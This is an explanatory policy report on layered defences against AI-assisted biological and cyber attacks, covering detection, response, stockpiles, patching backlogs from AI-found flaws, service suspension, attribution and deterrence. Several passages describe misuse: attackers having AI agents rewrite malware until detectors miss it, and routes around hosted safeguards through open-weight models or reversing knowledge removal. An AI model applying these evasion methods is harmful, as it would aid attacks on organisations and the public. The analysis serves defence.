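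Sewage monitoring would do little to detect an attack with a toxin or another agent that doesn't spread between people. Everyone affected might fall ill within days of a single release, so hospitals would probably notice before a sequencing laboratory did.

### The price of an earlier warning

If infections double every d days, a system that needs only one-rth as many infections to raise an alarm gives it earlier by

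time gained = d × log2(r)

If infections double every ten days, a system that needs a tenth as many infections to detect an outbreak will detect it about 33 days earlier (10 × log2(10)). In a city of a million people, this could mean an alarm after 200 infections instead of 2,000.

The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant and that people don't change their behaviour before the later alarm. It also assumes that both systems monitor the same people, process samples equally fast and raise the alarm at a fixed number of total infections. In a real outbreak, one crowded event can cause many of the first few hundred infections, so early spread can be very uneven.

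SecureBio's researchers have built a detector for signs of genetic engineering in sewage. In *Detecting genetically engineered viruses*, they estimate that it could find an engineered virus before 0.2% of the monitored population had caught it, if people shed the virus as they do the COVID-19 virus. The estimate assumes spending of about $1.5 million a year on sequencing. Ten times as much sequencing would lower the percentage to roughly 0.02%.

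If costs rise in proportion to the amount of sequencing, the first 33 days of extra warning would cost another $13.5 million a year and the next 33 days another $135 million. It may then be better to spend the money on faster processing. Cutting the processing delay from seven days to three gains four days however fast the outbreak grows. If infections double every three days, a tenfold increase in sequencing gains only ten days, so those four days are worth relatively more.

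The benefit of spending on more sites is harder to compare because it depends on where an outbreak starts. For a network that covers 4% of the country, adding some large cities and airports seems more urgent than making the existing sites ten times as sensitive.

### Finding an intruder

A cyber attack leaves traces in the victim's computers. Some detection software looks for signatures, which are features of malicious programs that security companies have already analysed. Other software looks for unusual behaviour, such as an accountant's login copying the whole customer database at 3 a.m. Signature detection causes few false alarms but misses new malicious programs. Behavioural detection can catch them, but it also raises false alarms when honest employees do unusual things.

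AI makes signatures less useful. In September 2026, Anthropic described a Russian espionage group that used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its tools. When one did, the agents rewrote and retested the tool until the product no longer recognised it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Some of its programs also stopped victims' computers from receiving new signatures.

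Anthropic concluded that AI had shifted the burden of detection back onto defenders, because attackers could in theory replace a tool faster than security companies could learn to recognise it. The case is strong evidence against relying on signatures, but weaker evidence against behavioural detection, because a rewritten program still has to steal passwords, read files or send data out of the network. Anthropic also saw the attackers' work more clearly than the victims' defences, so we can't tell from its account how often those defences succeeded.

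Attackers with stolen logins may not need a malicious program. Most intrusions by a set of criminals that Anthropic linked to the ShinyHunters group began with stolen logins. In one, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A separate, Chinese-speaking group used Claude to find unknown flaws in a major security product for detecting intrusions.

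Decoys can help detect attackers who change their tools. A company can plant a false password or database that no employee has any reason to use, so almost any use of it is suspicious and false alarms are very rare. But an attacker who goes straight to a real target may never touch the decoy, so companies still need behavioural detection. They also need to share their findings quickly, because a signature may now be useful for only hours.

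### False alarms and authority to act

Suppose each of CASPER's 27 sites tests one sample a week and 1% of samples cause a false alarm. The network would have about 14 false alarms a year, which staff could check. A national network of 1,000 sites would have 520 a year, or ten a week, and health officials might stop taking alarms seriously. Staff can rule out many false alarms by testing a second sample, but this takes time.

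Harmless laboratory waste can also look alarming. Grimm and colleagues could not rule out that some of the HIV fragments they found came from laboratory tools made with parts of the virus. A detector for engineered viruses could have the same problem. BioWatch, an American programme that samples city air for dangerous agents, had raised about 150 alarms by 2014, none of them caused by an attack.

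An outbreak caused by an attack may not look deliberate. Anthropic notes that a release of chikungunya would be hard to distinguish from a natural outbreak because the virus already circulates. In 1984, followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon and made 751 people ill. Health investigators first suspected poor hygiene among restaurant workers, and it took about a year to establish that the contamination was deliberate. A detector for genetic engineering would not have helped, because the group used ordinary salmonella.

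Such a detector can also miss an engineered virus if the attackers know how it works. SecureBio's researchers withhold the details for that reason, although this makes it harder for other scientists to find mistakes. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wants more investment in microbial forensics, which could help trace an agent to its source. Health officials shouldn't wait for the source to be traced, since patients need the same care whether the outbreak was natural or deliberate. Police should also start investigating early, because an attacker may still have material for a second release.

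Someone with authority has to act on a warning. CASPER can tell a health agency about measles, but it can't order tests or trace patients' contacts. Officials could agree in advance to respond to one unexplained alarm with a second sample and calls to nearby hospitals, and to a confirmed alarm by testing patients. They could save expensive measures, such as travel restrictions, until there is evidence that people are spreading a dangerous disease.

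Cyber defenders have less time for such steps. If attackers can take over a company's cloud systems in three hours, the analyst on duty needs permission to disconnect a server at night without waking a manager, even though some disconnections will be mistakes.

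## Response: limiting the damage

Response is the only layer that can reduce harm regardless of who attacked or which AI model they used. But doctors and engineers can respond only after people have fallen ill or systems have failed, so relying on response means accepting some harm. How much harm depends largely on how soon each measure is ready.

### Isolation, masks and clean air

Isolation can start first. Health workers isolate patients, trace their contacts and ask those contacts to stay at home. In 2003 such measures ended the SARS epidemic after about 8,000 cases, without a vaccine. SARS patients were most infectious when they were visibly ill, which made them fairly easy to find. Isolation is much harder with a disease like COVID-19, which people can pass on before they feel ill.

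Protective equipment lets people keep working near patients. An N95 respirator filters out at least 95% of test particles, but air leaks in around the edges, so US workplace rules assume that a well-fitted one cuts the wearer's exposure to a tenth. Reusable rubber respirators give similar protection and last for years, so a hospital can store one for each worker instead of hundreds of disposable ones.

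Cleaning the air also protects people who aren't wearing a mask. In a room where the air mixes well, the average amount of virus in the air is inversely proportional to how fast ventilation, filters or ultraviolet lamps remove or inactivate it. Raising that rate from one to five air changes an hour cuts the amount by 80%. Someone standing face to face with a patient benefits less.

These measures work even when no one knows exactly what the pathogen is. Most tests, drugs and vaccines target a particular pathogen, so attackers may be able to evade them by changing it, but a filter would still catch an altered virus. Kaelber (2026) warns in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that AI tools already help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, including to evade drugs.

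| Measure | How soon people can use it | Common causes of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | The same day | Spread before symptoms; patients who can't afford to miss work |
| Respirators | The same day from a local store; months if factories must expand | Small stockpiles |
| Air cleaning | Hours for portable filters in stock; months or years to refit buildings | Cost; shortage of installers |
| Tests | Days for the first laboratory method; 11 months for the first American home test sold without a prescription | Faulty kits; shortages |
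| Drugs | 5 months to show that an old drug, dexamethasone, saved lives; 10 months for a new antibody; 23 months for the pill Paxlovid | Clinical trials; manufacturing |
| Vaccines | 326 days to the first authorisation after a full trial in a Western country | Clinical trials; manufacturing |

The times for tests, drugs and vaccines come from COVID-19 and start when scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020.

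Treatment matters more than isolation when an agent doesn't spread between people. Antibiotics can prevent anthrax if people start them soon after exposure. Hospitals have antidotes for nerve agents, but a badly poisoned patient may need one within minutes.

### A vaccine in 100 days

In 2021 the G7 endorsed a plan to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, leads the effort. The Brown University Pandemic Center's *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (2026), written with CEPI and RAND Europe, examines how defence and health agencies could work together to meet the 100-day target.

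Even 100 days is a long time in an epidemic. If infections double every ten days and nothing slows them, 200 infections would grow to about 205,000 in that time. If it then took another 60 days to vaccinate enough people, the total would reach about 13 million.

Physical protection has to come first because it can slow this growth while scientists develop the vaccine. If isolation, masks and cleaner air lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, the 200 infections would grow to only 6,400 in 100 days.

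It takes less protection than one might expect to stop the growth altogether. If infections double every d days and each infection leads to the next after an average of g days, the share of transmission that people must prevent is roughly

1 − 2^(−g/d)

With a gap of five days and a doubling time of ten, each infected person infects about 1.4 others, so preventing 29% of transmission is enough to stop the growth. If infections double every three days instead, the required reduction is about 69%, which would be very hard to keep up for months. The formula treats everyone as alike, whereas real outbreaks spread less evenly, but it shows why several mediocre measures together could be enough against a slower-spreading disease.

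AI can also speed up the search for treatments. Kaelber writes that the share of AI-designed proteins that bind to their intended target rose from about one in a thousand in 2022 to half in 2025. This could save months in developing an antibody drug, but companies still have to test the drug in people and make millions of doses. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that AI helps attackers faster than it helps defenders, since physical defences don't improve as fast as computing. That is a good reason to buy respirators and filters in advance.

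### Stockpiles and money

The US Strategic National Stockpile has enough smallpox vaccine for every American, but it has been much less well stocked with general protective equipment. At the start of COVID-19 it held roughly 12 million N95 respirators, while officials thought a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year. By January 2022 it had more than 750 million, and the government offered 400 million of them to the public. At the officials' estimated rate of use, the other 350 million would last about five weeks.

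Kaelber calls the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses the cornerstone of defence against AI-related biological risk. Vaccines and drugs for known threats are worth storing because they are ready on the first day of an outbreak. But if a stockpile is built around a published list, attackers can see which agents are missing from it. The European Leadership Network's *Deterrence without destruction* recommends both stockpiling advanced protective equipment and speeding up the development of countermeasures for new diseases.

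Congress gave the stockpile about $980 million in fiscal 2024 and put another $825 million into Project BioShield, which buys countermeasures that have few other customers. In May 2025 the health department cancelled awards to Moderna worth about $766 million, mainly for bird flu vaccines, and that August it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Officials said mRNA vaccines protected too poorly against respiratory infections. But the vaccine that reached authorisation in 326 days was an mRNA vaccine, so the cuts make the 100-day target harder to meet.

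Funding tends to rise after a disaster and then fall. Funding for state public health laboratories rose from about $20 million in 2001 to $200 million in 2003, after the anthrax letters, and fell to about $70 million by 2008, according to War on the Rocks. International funding is also uncertain. CIDRAP's *Quick takes* reports a dispute over $600 million that Congress had approved for Gavi, the global vaccine alliance. Because masks expire and trained staff leave, a steady $100 million a year would probably do more good than $500 million once every five years.

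### Software flaws found faster than people fix them

A patch, a software update that removes a flaw, is the nearest thing to a vaccine against cyber attacks. AI has made flaws much easier to find, but people still have to check and fix them.

Anthropic's programme for trusted defenders, Project Glasswing, shows where the work piles up. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source software that it scans itself:

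| Stage, up to November 2, 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic's total grew by nearly 12,000 findings in two months, while the number marked as fixed grew by 15.

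*Glasswing* (2026), from the German technology site KIberblick, explains that Anthropic's higher figure of 629 includes patches from maintainers who never replied to its report. It also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and that the ledger leaves out what partners such as Microsoft quietly fix in their own products. But even on Anthropic's count, maintainers have patched only 12% of the flaws reported to them. In May, according to a copy of the figures posted by Openwall (2026), they had patched 97 of 1,596, or 6%. The share has since doubled, but the number of reported but unpatched flaws has tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

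Maintainers are often volunteers, and many reports waste their time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had assessed 25 of 34 reports from Anthropic when VulnCheck wrote its review. He found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its human capacity to check findings is the bottleneck. It has sent thousands of unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, which leaves the checking to those maintainers.

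Verifying flaws before reporting them seems to work better. KIberblick runs its own small AI search for flaws and checks each finding first. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. A project that small can choose easier cases, but the difference is large enough that AI companies should probably spend more on checking flaws and writing patches, even if they find fewer.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that in January 2027 Anthropic will start giving maintainers 30 days to work on a serious flaw before its technical details become public. A deadline puts pressure on slow companies, but if an overworked volunteer can't meet it, attackers could get the details before users get a patch.

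### How many flaws attackers use

The number of software flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports VulnCheck's estimate that attackers exploit about 1.4% of them. That share has stayed steady, so the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too.

Other counts differ. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google found exploitation had grown by almost 100%. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports a smaller rise, found by Cisco's security researchers using the US government's narrower list. The website Zero Day Clock does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published, because the published total has grown partly through a rule change that lets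 more organisations record flaws.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws it credits Anthropic with finding, and concluded that the company had exaggerated the danger. But the number could also be low because defenders fixed the flaws in time, so it is little evidence of what would have happened if attackers had found them first.

Attackers are getting faster. KIberblick cites VulnCheck's finding that the median time between publication of a flaw and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). The two companies must be counting different sets of flaws, so their figures can't be compared directly.

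### Patches that cause outages

Hurried patching has its own risks, because emergency patches often change the core of a system within hours and without full testing. In November 2026 a string of failures hit email, airlines, banks and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA). *Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026) reports that the causes companies and agencies gave included a network upgrade, a router and a software release. Officials found no sign that the failures were connected, but security experts told Reuters that the rush to patch was probably a major factor (*Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The Associated Press reported that the director of national intelligence blamed patching for the NSA's failure.

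Suppose an organisation has 1,000 patches to install, and each has a 0.5% chance of causing an outage if staff skip the tests. Installing all of them untested would cause about five outages. If staff could narrow the urgent ones to 50, installing only those untested would carry about a one-in-four chance of an outage.

In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA told federal agencies to sort patches in this way. KIberblick lists the four questions they must ask:

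1. Can people reach the system from the internet?
2. Have attackers already used the flaw?
3. Can they automate the whole attack?
4. How much control would they gain?

In the worst case, the agency must fix the flaw within three days and check whether someone has already broken in. Other patches can go to a few machines first and then to the rest if nothing breaks.

After an attack succeeds, staff have to disconnect infected machines, restore data from backups and sometimes rebuild everything, because patches don't repair damage already done. After NotPetya struck the shipping company Maersk in 2017, its staff reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. They could restore the directory of users and machines only because a power cut in Ghana had kept one copy offline during the attack. A backup that attackers can't reach through the network and staff who have practised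 using it are therefore among the most valuable protections a company can have.

### Suspending an AI service

A provider can restrict a hosted model within minutes. It can ban an account, cancel an access key, switch off a feature such as web browsing, block a region or withdraw the model for everyone. These measures help most while attackers are still using the model. If AI agents are moving through a company's network, suspending them could stop the attack, at least until the attackers switch to another model. The measures help less against a biological attacker, who may have finished using the model months before anyone falls ill.

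Withdrawing a model from everyone can also hurt defenders, who may be using it to repair the damage. It would usually be better to restrict one capability and leave verified security teams and hospitals with access. Those organisations should have a second model ready, because the provider may not have time during an emergency to work out which customers should keep access.

The company can suspend a service under its terms of use. In the European Union, the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a provider that refuses. No American statute appears to give an agency a general power to take an AI service offline. A court can order a service offline, and the government can restrict foreign access, as it did with Claude Mythos in June, but neither route was designed for emergencies that require action within hours. Congress could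 decide in advance who may give such an order, on what evidence, for how long and with what right of appeal.

Like a ban, a suspension can't undo the help attackers have already received. It also doesn't affect published or stolen weights, or other companies' models trained on the suspended model's answers. Investigators need the provider to preserve the attackers' records before closing their accounts.

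### Finding out who did it

Attribution means working out who carried out an attack. Investigators combine three kinds of evidence. Forensic evidence, such as a pathogen's genome or the impurities in a chemical, comes from the weapon itself. Intelligence includes intercepted messages and reports from informants. Digital evidence includes server logs, payment records, the code of a malicious program and conversations with a chatbot.

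Forensic evidence alone is rarely enough to identify an attacker. The FBI took almost seven years to identify its main suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks, partly by matching the spores to a flask in his laboratory. In 2011 a National Academies panel concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. After someone poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in 2018, the British government named the nerve agent and blamed Russia within eight days, drawing on intelligence as well as chemistry. More than 20 countries then expelled Russian diplomats.

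Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that one state is guilty, then find forensic, intelligence and digital evidence that is respectively four, five and three times as likely if it is guilty than if it is not. If the three pieces of evidence are independent, the odds of guilt rise from 1:9 to 60:9, a probability of 87%. If the digital evidence turns out to be worthless, the probability falls to 69%. Either figure might justify sanctions, but neither would be enough for a criminal conviction.

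Attackers plant false evidence. The program that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained code that implicated North Korea, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military officers. AI could make such imitation easier. According to EconoTimes, Jeremie Harris, the head of Gladstone AI, has said that evidence may not be enough to identify an attacker with confidence. An attacker who used an open-weight model leaves no conversation records with a provider, and a provider that deletes records after 30 days may have none left from a plot that took a year.

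Even when governments correctly identify an attacker, they may be unsure how to respond. The Cipher Brief's *Deterrence Is Not Enough in the Age of Synthetic Asymmetry* gives the example of a pipeline shutdown by criminals or state proxies, which a government could treat as a crime or an act of war. Allies are more likely to support a penalty if they have agreed beforehand on how much evidence they need.

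### Whether resilience deters attackers

*Biodeterrence in an Era of Convergent Threats*, from the US military research institute INSS, treats accurate attribution and a timely response as conditions for deterrence. Governments also have to convince attackers that punishment will follow. Robert Kadlec, a US defence official, has promised that "those who employ biological weapons will regret their choice", according to DVIDS's *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout*. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) bases its strategy on a society's ability to withstand an attack.

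An attacker who weighs the odds goes ahead only if

s × b > c + a × k

where s is the chance of success, b is the value of success to the attacker, c is the cost of the attack, a is the chance of punishment and k is how bad the punishment would be. Suppose s is 50%, b is 100, c is 10, a is 20% and k is 100. The attack is then worth 50 and costs 30, so it goes ahead. If better vaccines and hospitals halve the chance of success, it is worth only 25, and the attacker gives up. Raising the chance of punishment to 50% would also be enough, because the cost would rise to 60.

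Attackers who expect to die and don't care about punishment would have a cost of only 10, so they would attack even after the defences have halved their chance of success. They may also count a few hundred deaths as a success. Resilience could still lead some of them to choose a different weapon, such as a bomb, which would do terrible harm but could not spread from person to person.

INSS's *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* objects that responding after an attack does too little to hurt the attacker, and that countermeasures take time to develop, make and deliver. A state may achieve its aim in that time, for example by weakening an army for a month. This is a good argument for keeping the threat of punishment against states, but a weaker one against spending on resilience, since respirators, clean air and offline backups reduce the harm even when they deter no one.

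## Which attackers each layer reaches, and what falls between

A measure that stops one type of attacker may have no effect on another. The table shows how far each layer reaches each type of attacker as of December 2026, mainly in the United States. "Strong" means that a layer can act on most of the ways an attacker of that type would probably proceed, "partial" means some of them, and "none" means almost none. The ratings are judgements about reach alone, so a layer rated "strong" can still fail often. Ratings in the criminal column are for extortion by hacking, and those in the other columns are for a biological attack.

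| | Lone novice | Small trained group | Criminal organisation | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Strong: police can make an arrest once preparation starts | Strong: conspiracy law covers joint planning | Partial: some countries shelter hackers | Partial: treaties bind it, but nobody inspects for biological weapons |
| Evaluation | Strong: most tests ask what novices could do | Partial: few tests cover trained people or biological design tools | Partial: hacking tests are good but can follow an open release | Partial: outsiders can't test its own models |
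| Hosted safeguards | Strong: popular chatbots filter requests and keep records | Partial: no reach over private copies of open models | Partial: same, and stolen accounts hide the user | Partial: no reach over its own models |
| Research oversight | None: no institution reviews work at home | Partial: covers members who work in a supervised laboratory | None: hacking needs no laboratory | None: the state would be reviewing itself |
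| Synthesis screening | Partial: not every seller screens | Partial: same, and a real company looks legitimate | None: hacking needs no DNA | None: it can make its own DNA |
| Financial controls | None: small purchases look ordinary | Partial: donations and odd equipment may stand out | Strong: ransoms have to become spendable money | Partial: covers foreign purchases |
| Detection | Partial: perhaps only a relative notices | Partial: several institutions each hold one clue | Partial: depends on the victim's own monitoring | Partial: depends on spies, then on disease surveillance |
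| Response | Strong: doctors needn't know who did it | Strong: same | Strong: victims can restore from backups | Partial: it may choose an agent that resists stored drugs |

Evaluation does not act on attackers directly, so its marks show whether testers examine the models and skills that matter for each attacker. Research oversight and synthesis screening would not reach the novice or the small group if they turned to hacking.

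Four layers have strong reach against the novice, but none has strong reach against the state programme. The small trained group may be the most worrying of the four attackers. Every layer covers some of its routes, but only law and response cover most of them, and police can't use the law until somebody notices the plot.

### Tracing the four attackers

For a lone novice, hosted safeguards will probably matter first, because most beginners will ask a popular chatbot before they try anything harder. A refusal may end the attempt, and persistent questions may bring the account to a human reviewer. If the novice runs an open-weight model at home, no AI company sees the questions, and a DNA seller may be the first outsider able to object. After that, only response remains. It would often be unneeded because a novice is likely to fail in the laboratory, but the cause would be a lack of skill,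 which no institution controls.

A small trained group needs fewer answers from a chatbot, and its questions look more like those of ordinary scientists. The first layer likely to matter is therefore synthesis screening or, if a member works in a supervised laboratory, that laboratory's safety office. After that, the group's bank and suppliers may each have some of the evidence. If nobody puts that evidence together, the last layer is the health services, which have to detect and contain the outbreak.

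Aum Shinrikyo met almost no resistance of this kind. It had its own laboratories, where no outside committee reviewed its work. *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts that in July 1993 the group sprayed a liquid containing anthrax bacteria from the roof of an eight-storey building in Tokyo. No layer stopped the attack, but the group's technical failures meant that nobody fell ill.

If a criminal organisation uses a hosted model for hacking, the first layer it meets may be the provider's monitoring. If it uses a private copy of an open model, the first layer is the victim's security staff. The last layer is the victim's ability to restore its systems. Financial controls, such as freezing a ransom, usually act after the damage, so they can make the next attack less profitable but can't restore the victim's systems.

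Fear of the consequences is likely to be the first restraint on a state programme. The government's scientists may use a foreign chatbot, as Anthropic's cases suggest, but a ban would mostly just slow them down. CGSR (2026), a workshop summary from a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reports that experts widely expect states to use biological agents covertly. A government that expects to stay hidden has less to fear, so deterrence by punishment depends on detecting the attack and tracing it quickly. If deterrence fails, the remaining layer is the medical response in every country the disease reaches, possibly including the attacker's own.

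### RAND's nine measures

RAND's August 2026 study, as ScholarPeer describes it, uses six attacker profiles and reaches a similar division of labour. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, also wrote *Newly created viruses are a warning*, so the essay and the study count as one view.

Axios describes the study's nine proposed measures, which fall into four classes. The first manages access to information and includes the tiered access to biological data that Guerra favours. The second disrupts access to materials, as synthesis screening is meant to do. The third looks for early signs of misuse, for which the study suggests pooling warnings from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies. The fourth deters attackers, partly through public-health preparedness.

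The main finding is that the harder attackers are to deter, the easier they tend to be to disrupt. An ideologically driven group may not care about punishment, but it usually has to get knowledge and materials from other people. A state has its own scientists and factories, but threats to its territory, trade or government's survival may deter it.

This is a sensible way to divide the work, but it may not last. INSS argues that smaller states, private groups and even skilled individuals are gaining abilities that once belonged to state programmes. A group with something like a state's abilities and no fear of punishment would be hard to deter or disrupt. Guerra told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology, so such a group is still mainly a future problem. INSS proposes "deterrence by disruption", in which governments interfere with an attacker's preparations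 instead of relying on defences alone. To do that, they have to find the preparations, which is what the existing layers do worst against small groups.

Controls on data and DNA are the clearest examples of measures that are less effective if only the United States adopts them, because people can look for both in another country. A national stockpile of respirators, by contrast, works regardless of what other governments do.

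The hardest measures would take more than four years to build, longer than a presidential term, so a president who starts one would need a second term or a successor to finish it. Anyone planning a defence for 2031 also has to guess what models people will be able to download by then, since open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by about five months at hacking.

The study focuses on preventing a release and covers coping with one in much less detail. That focus partly explains why it favors information and material controls, so it can't show that a government should spend more on prevention than on hospitals.

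### Weaknesses that several layers share

Counting layers overstates the protection if one weakness can defeat several of them.

Many layers rely on similar lists of known agents to determine which organisms a laboratory must register, which exports need a licence, which DNA orders a seller examines and which drugs a government stores. An article in War on the Rocks argues that adversaries can already design threats on a computer to evade surveillance and defeat stored treatments.

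That seems too strong for late 2026, given that Guerra wrote in September that AI models could not yet design viruses that infect humans. The AI-designed viruses announced in August were also more than 90% similar to known ones, according to Scientific American, so software that looks for relatives of a listed organism might still recognise such designs. The better reason to worry is that the lists resemble one another, so an agent missing from one is probably missing from the rest.

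The remedy is for at least one layer to work without a list. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* describes a British example, mSCAPE, which uses metagenomic sequencing. The American gain-of-function policy is another example because it covers any biological agent. Neither helps a DNA seller decide about an order today, but an agent missing from the seller's list would at least not escape every other layer.

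No reviewer can reliably infer intent from dual-use work. Suppose a scientist at a government institute proposes to study how a virus evades immunity, in order to improve a vaccine. An AI company, a safety committee and a DNA seller would all see the same plausible project and respectable employer. If each wrongly approved 20% of dishonest applicants and their errors were independent, fewer than 1% of those applicants would get past all three. If all three relied on the employer's word, as many as 20% could. A fourth reviewer who also relied on it would add almost nothing. Evidence from another source, such as a colleague's complaint or a purchase that doesn't fit the project, would help more.

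National jurisdiction limits law, research oversight, screening and financial controls in similar ways, so a group working in a country with weak rules may escape all four layers at once.

Another common weakness is reliance on voluntary safeguards. The Belfer Center finds American AI governance too dependent on companies' own restraint, which varies between companies and can give way under competition. That pressure could weaken several companies' safeguards at the same time. The United States has no comprehensive federal requirement for securing model weights, review before release, outside audits or incident reports. Biology has the same problem. Scientific American notes that the precautions taken with August's AI-designed viruses were largely voluntary.

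The last shared weakness is the delay between noticing something and acting on it. In 1993 neighbours of Aum's building in Tokyo complained about a foul smell, and officials collected a sample of liquid there. Microbiologists did not identify anthrax in the sample until they tested it between 1999 and 2001, after the group had attacked the subway with sarin.

AI adds new institutions to this problem. An AI company may see a worrying conversation without knowing what intelligence agencies know about the user, while the agencies can't see the conversation. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense describes a similar split, in which developers and the government each lack knowledge that the other has. Agencies also disagree about what to look for. According to National Academies proceedings, American counterterrorism agencies think of biological threats mainly as terrorism by non-state groups,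 while other experts characterise the threat differently. A warning about a foreign institute could therefore reach an office that thinks another office should handle it.

*Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop held alongside that year's AI summit in Paris. Experts there saw sharing information between AI and biosecurity specialists, while protecting privacy, as a key to early warning.

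### Three priorities

Nobody working on these gaps can fund everything at once, and people disagree about what should come first. Broadly, some would restrict access to dangerous AI capabilities, some would control physical materials, and some would make society better able to withstand an attack.

Restricting capability is attractive because it acts early and covers both biological and cyber attacks. Only a few companies build the strongest models, so a rule for those companies could affect millions of users. Delay is also risky, because nobody can recall published weights or data. Developers accept that restricting capability won't be enough. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes the safeguards a developer controls from those that have to exist elsewhere in society.

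Supporters of material controls point out that a biological plan harms nobody until someone carries it out. DNA screening works whether or not an attacker uses AI, and it leaves scientists free to read and publish. But it does nothing to stop hacking and little to stop state attackers.

Resilience has the widest reach. A hospital with clean air and enough respirators is safer during an attack, a laboratory accident or an ordinary flu season, and nobody has to work out an attacker's intent beforehand. Georgetown University's CSET stresses that pathogens and toxins can already cause great harm without AI, so governments need tools that work whatever the source. The obvious objection is that relying on resilience means accepting some harm first.

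A ranking by feasibility and likely impact did not produce a winner. Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development*, collected proposals from many earlier reports and chose seven strategies:

1. removing dangerous knowledge from models
2. filtering the requests and answers of biological design tools
3. using AI agents for biosecurity
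4. paying people who find flaws in safeguards
5. enforcing existing controls on materials and equipment
6. improving disease surveillance and the tracing of attacks
7. checking audit logs and other data about a design before anyone makes the DNA

The list focuses mostly on AI models and tools, but it also includes materials and surveillance. Its first strategy is less promising for open-weight models, because users can sometimes reverse it. The seventh is unusual because it connects two layers. A record of how someone designed a sequence could help a DNA seller judge the order.

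### The facts in dispute

People's priorities depend partly on how much they think AI already helps attackers. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, conclude from examples of models' answers that models can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. By contrast, for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, who gave nine reasons why attacks are rare. Olvera concludes that AI may change less in the near term than many people expect.

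Both kinds of evidence have limits. Good instructions don't show that a reader could follow them, and experienced scientists may be poor judges of how much a new tool will help other people. The large laboratory trial favours Olvera's view, but it tested only novices using 2025 models. In Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026), a former official expresses a narrower worry, that AI gives people with "some limited experience" a better chance of success in experiments. No published laboratory trial has tested such people.

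AI-enabled biology still takes a huge amount of manual laboratory work, according to the same Axios article, but it is unclear how long this will remain an obstacle. As long as it does, controls on materials and laboratories will stay valuable, even when everyone has an excellent chatbot. If AI agents and automated laboratories take over most of the work, access to those laboratories will matter more than access to advice.

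Sources also disagree about whether defence can keep up. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises a 2025 RAND study in which Casey Aveggio and colleagues found that four of the five differences they examined between attack and defence favour the attacker. The fifth, access to resources, favours defenders only slightly. CGSR's workshop summary sounds more hopeful. It describes the technologies for a strong defence as largely available, but adds that nobody has yet combined them into a defence in depth. The two sources could both be right, because an attacker can use one tool as soon as it works, while a new test protects few people until laboratories, hospitals and health departments all use it.

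People disagree about how seriously to take the most extreme attacks. *Possible Is Not Plausible* (Arnold and Mauroni, 2026) argues that worst-case scenarios have come to dominate policy on unconventional weapons. The historical record gives this view some support, since the anthrax letters killed five people and the poisoning of salad bars in Oregon killed nobody. RAND's analysts, by contrast, studied only events at least ten times as bad as COVID-19.

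These views differ largely because nobody can measure how likely a catastrophic attack is. An event that kills 290 million people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year causes an average of 29,000 deaths a year, which would justify heavy spending. At 1 in 10 million, the average is 29 deaths, and almost any hospital programme would be a better use of the money. Nobody can tell from past attacks which of these probabilities is closer to the truth. This uncertainty favours measures that also help in smaller emergencies, because they would be worth having even if Arnold and Mauroni are right.

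The three priorities compete less than their supporters sometimes suggest, because they draw on different resources. AI companies would pay much of the cost of restricting capability, material controls mostly need a new law, and resilience needs public money for many years. Where they do compete for public money, resilience has the best claim to most of it, because it reaches every attacker and its value doesn't depend on who is right about uplift. Restrictions on capability should be strictest where a mistake can't be undone, above all before a developer publishes the weights of a model with dangerous new abilities.

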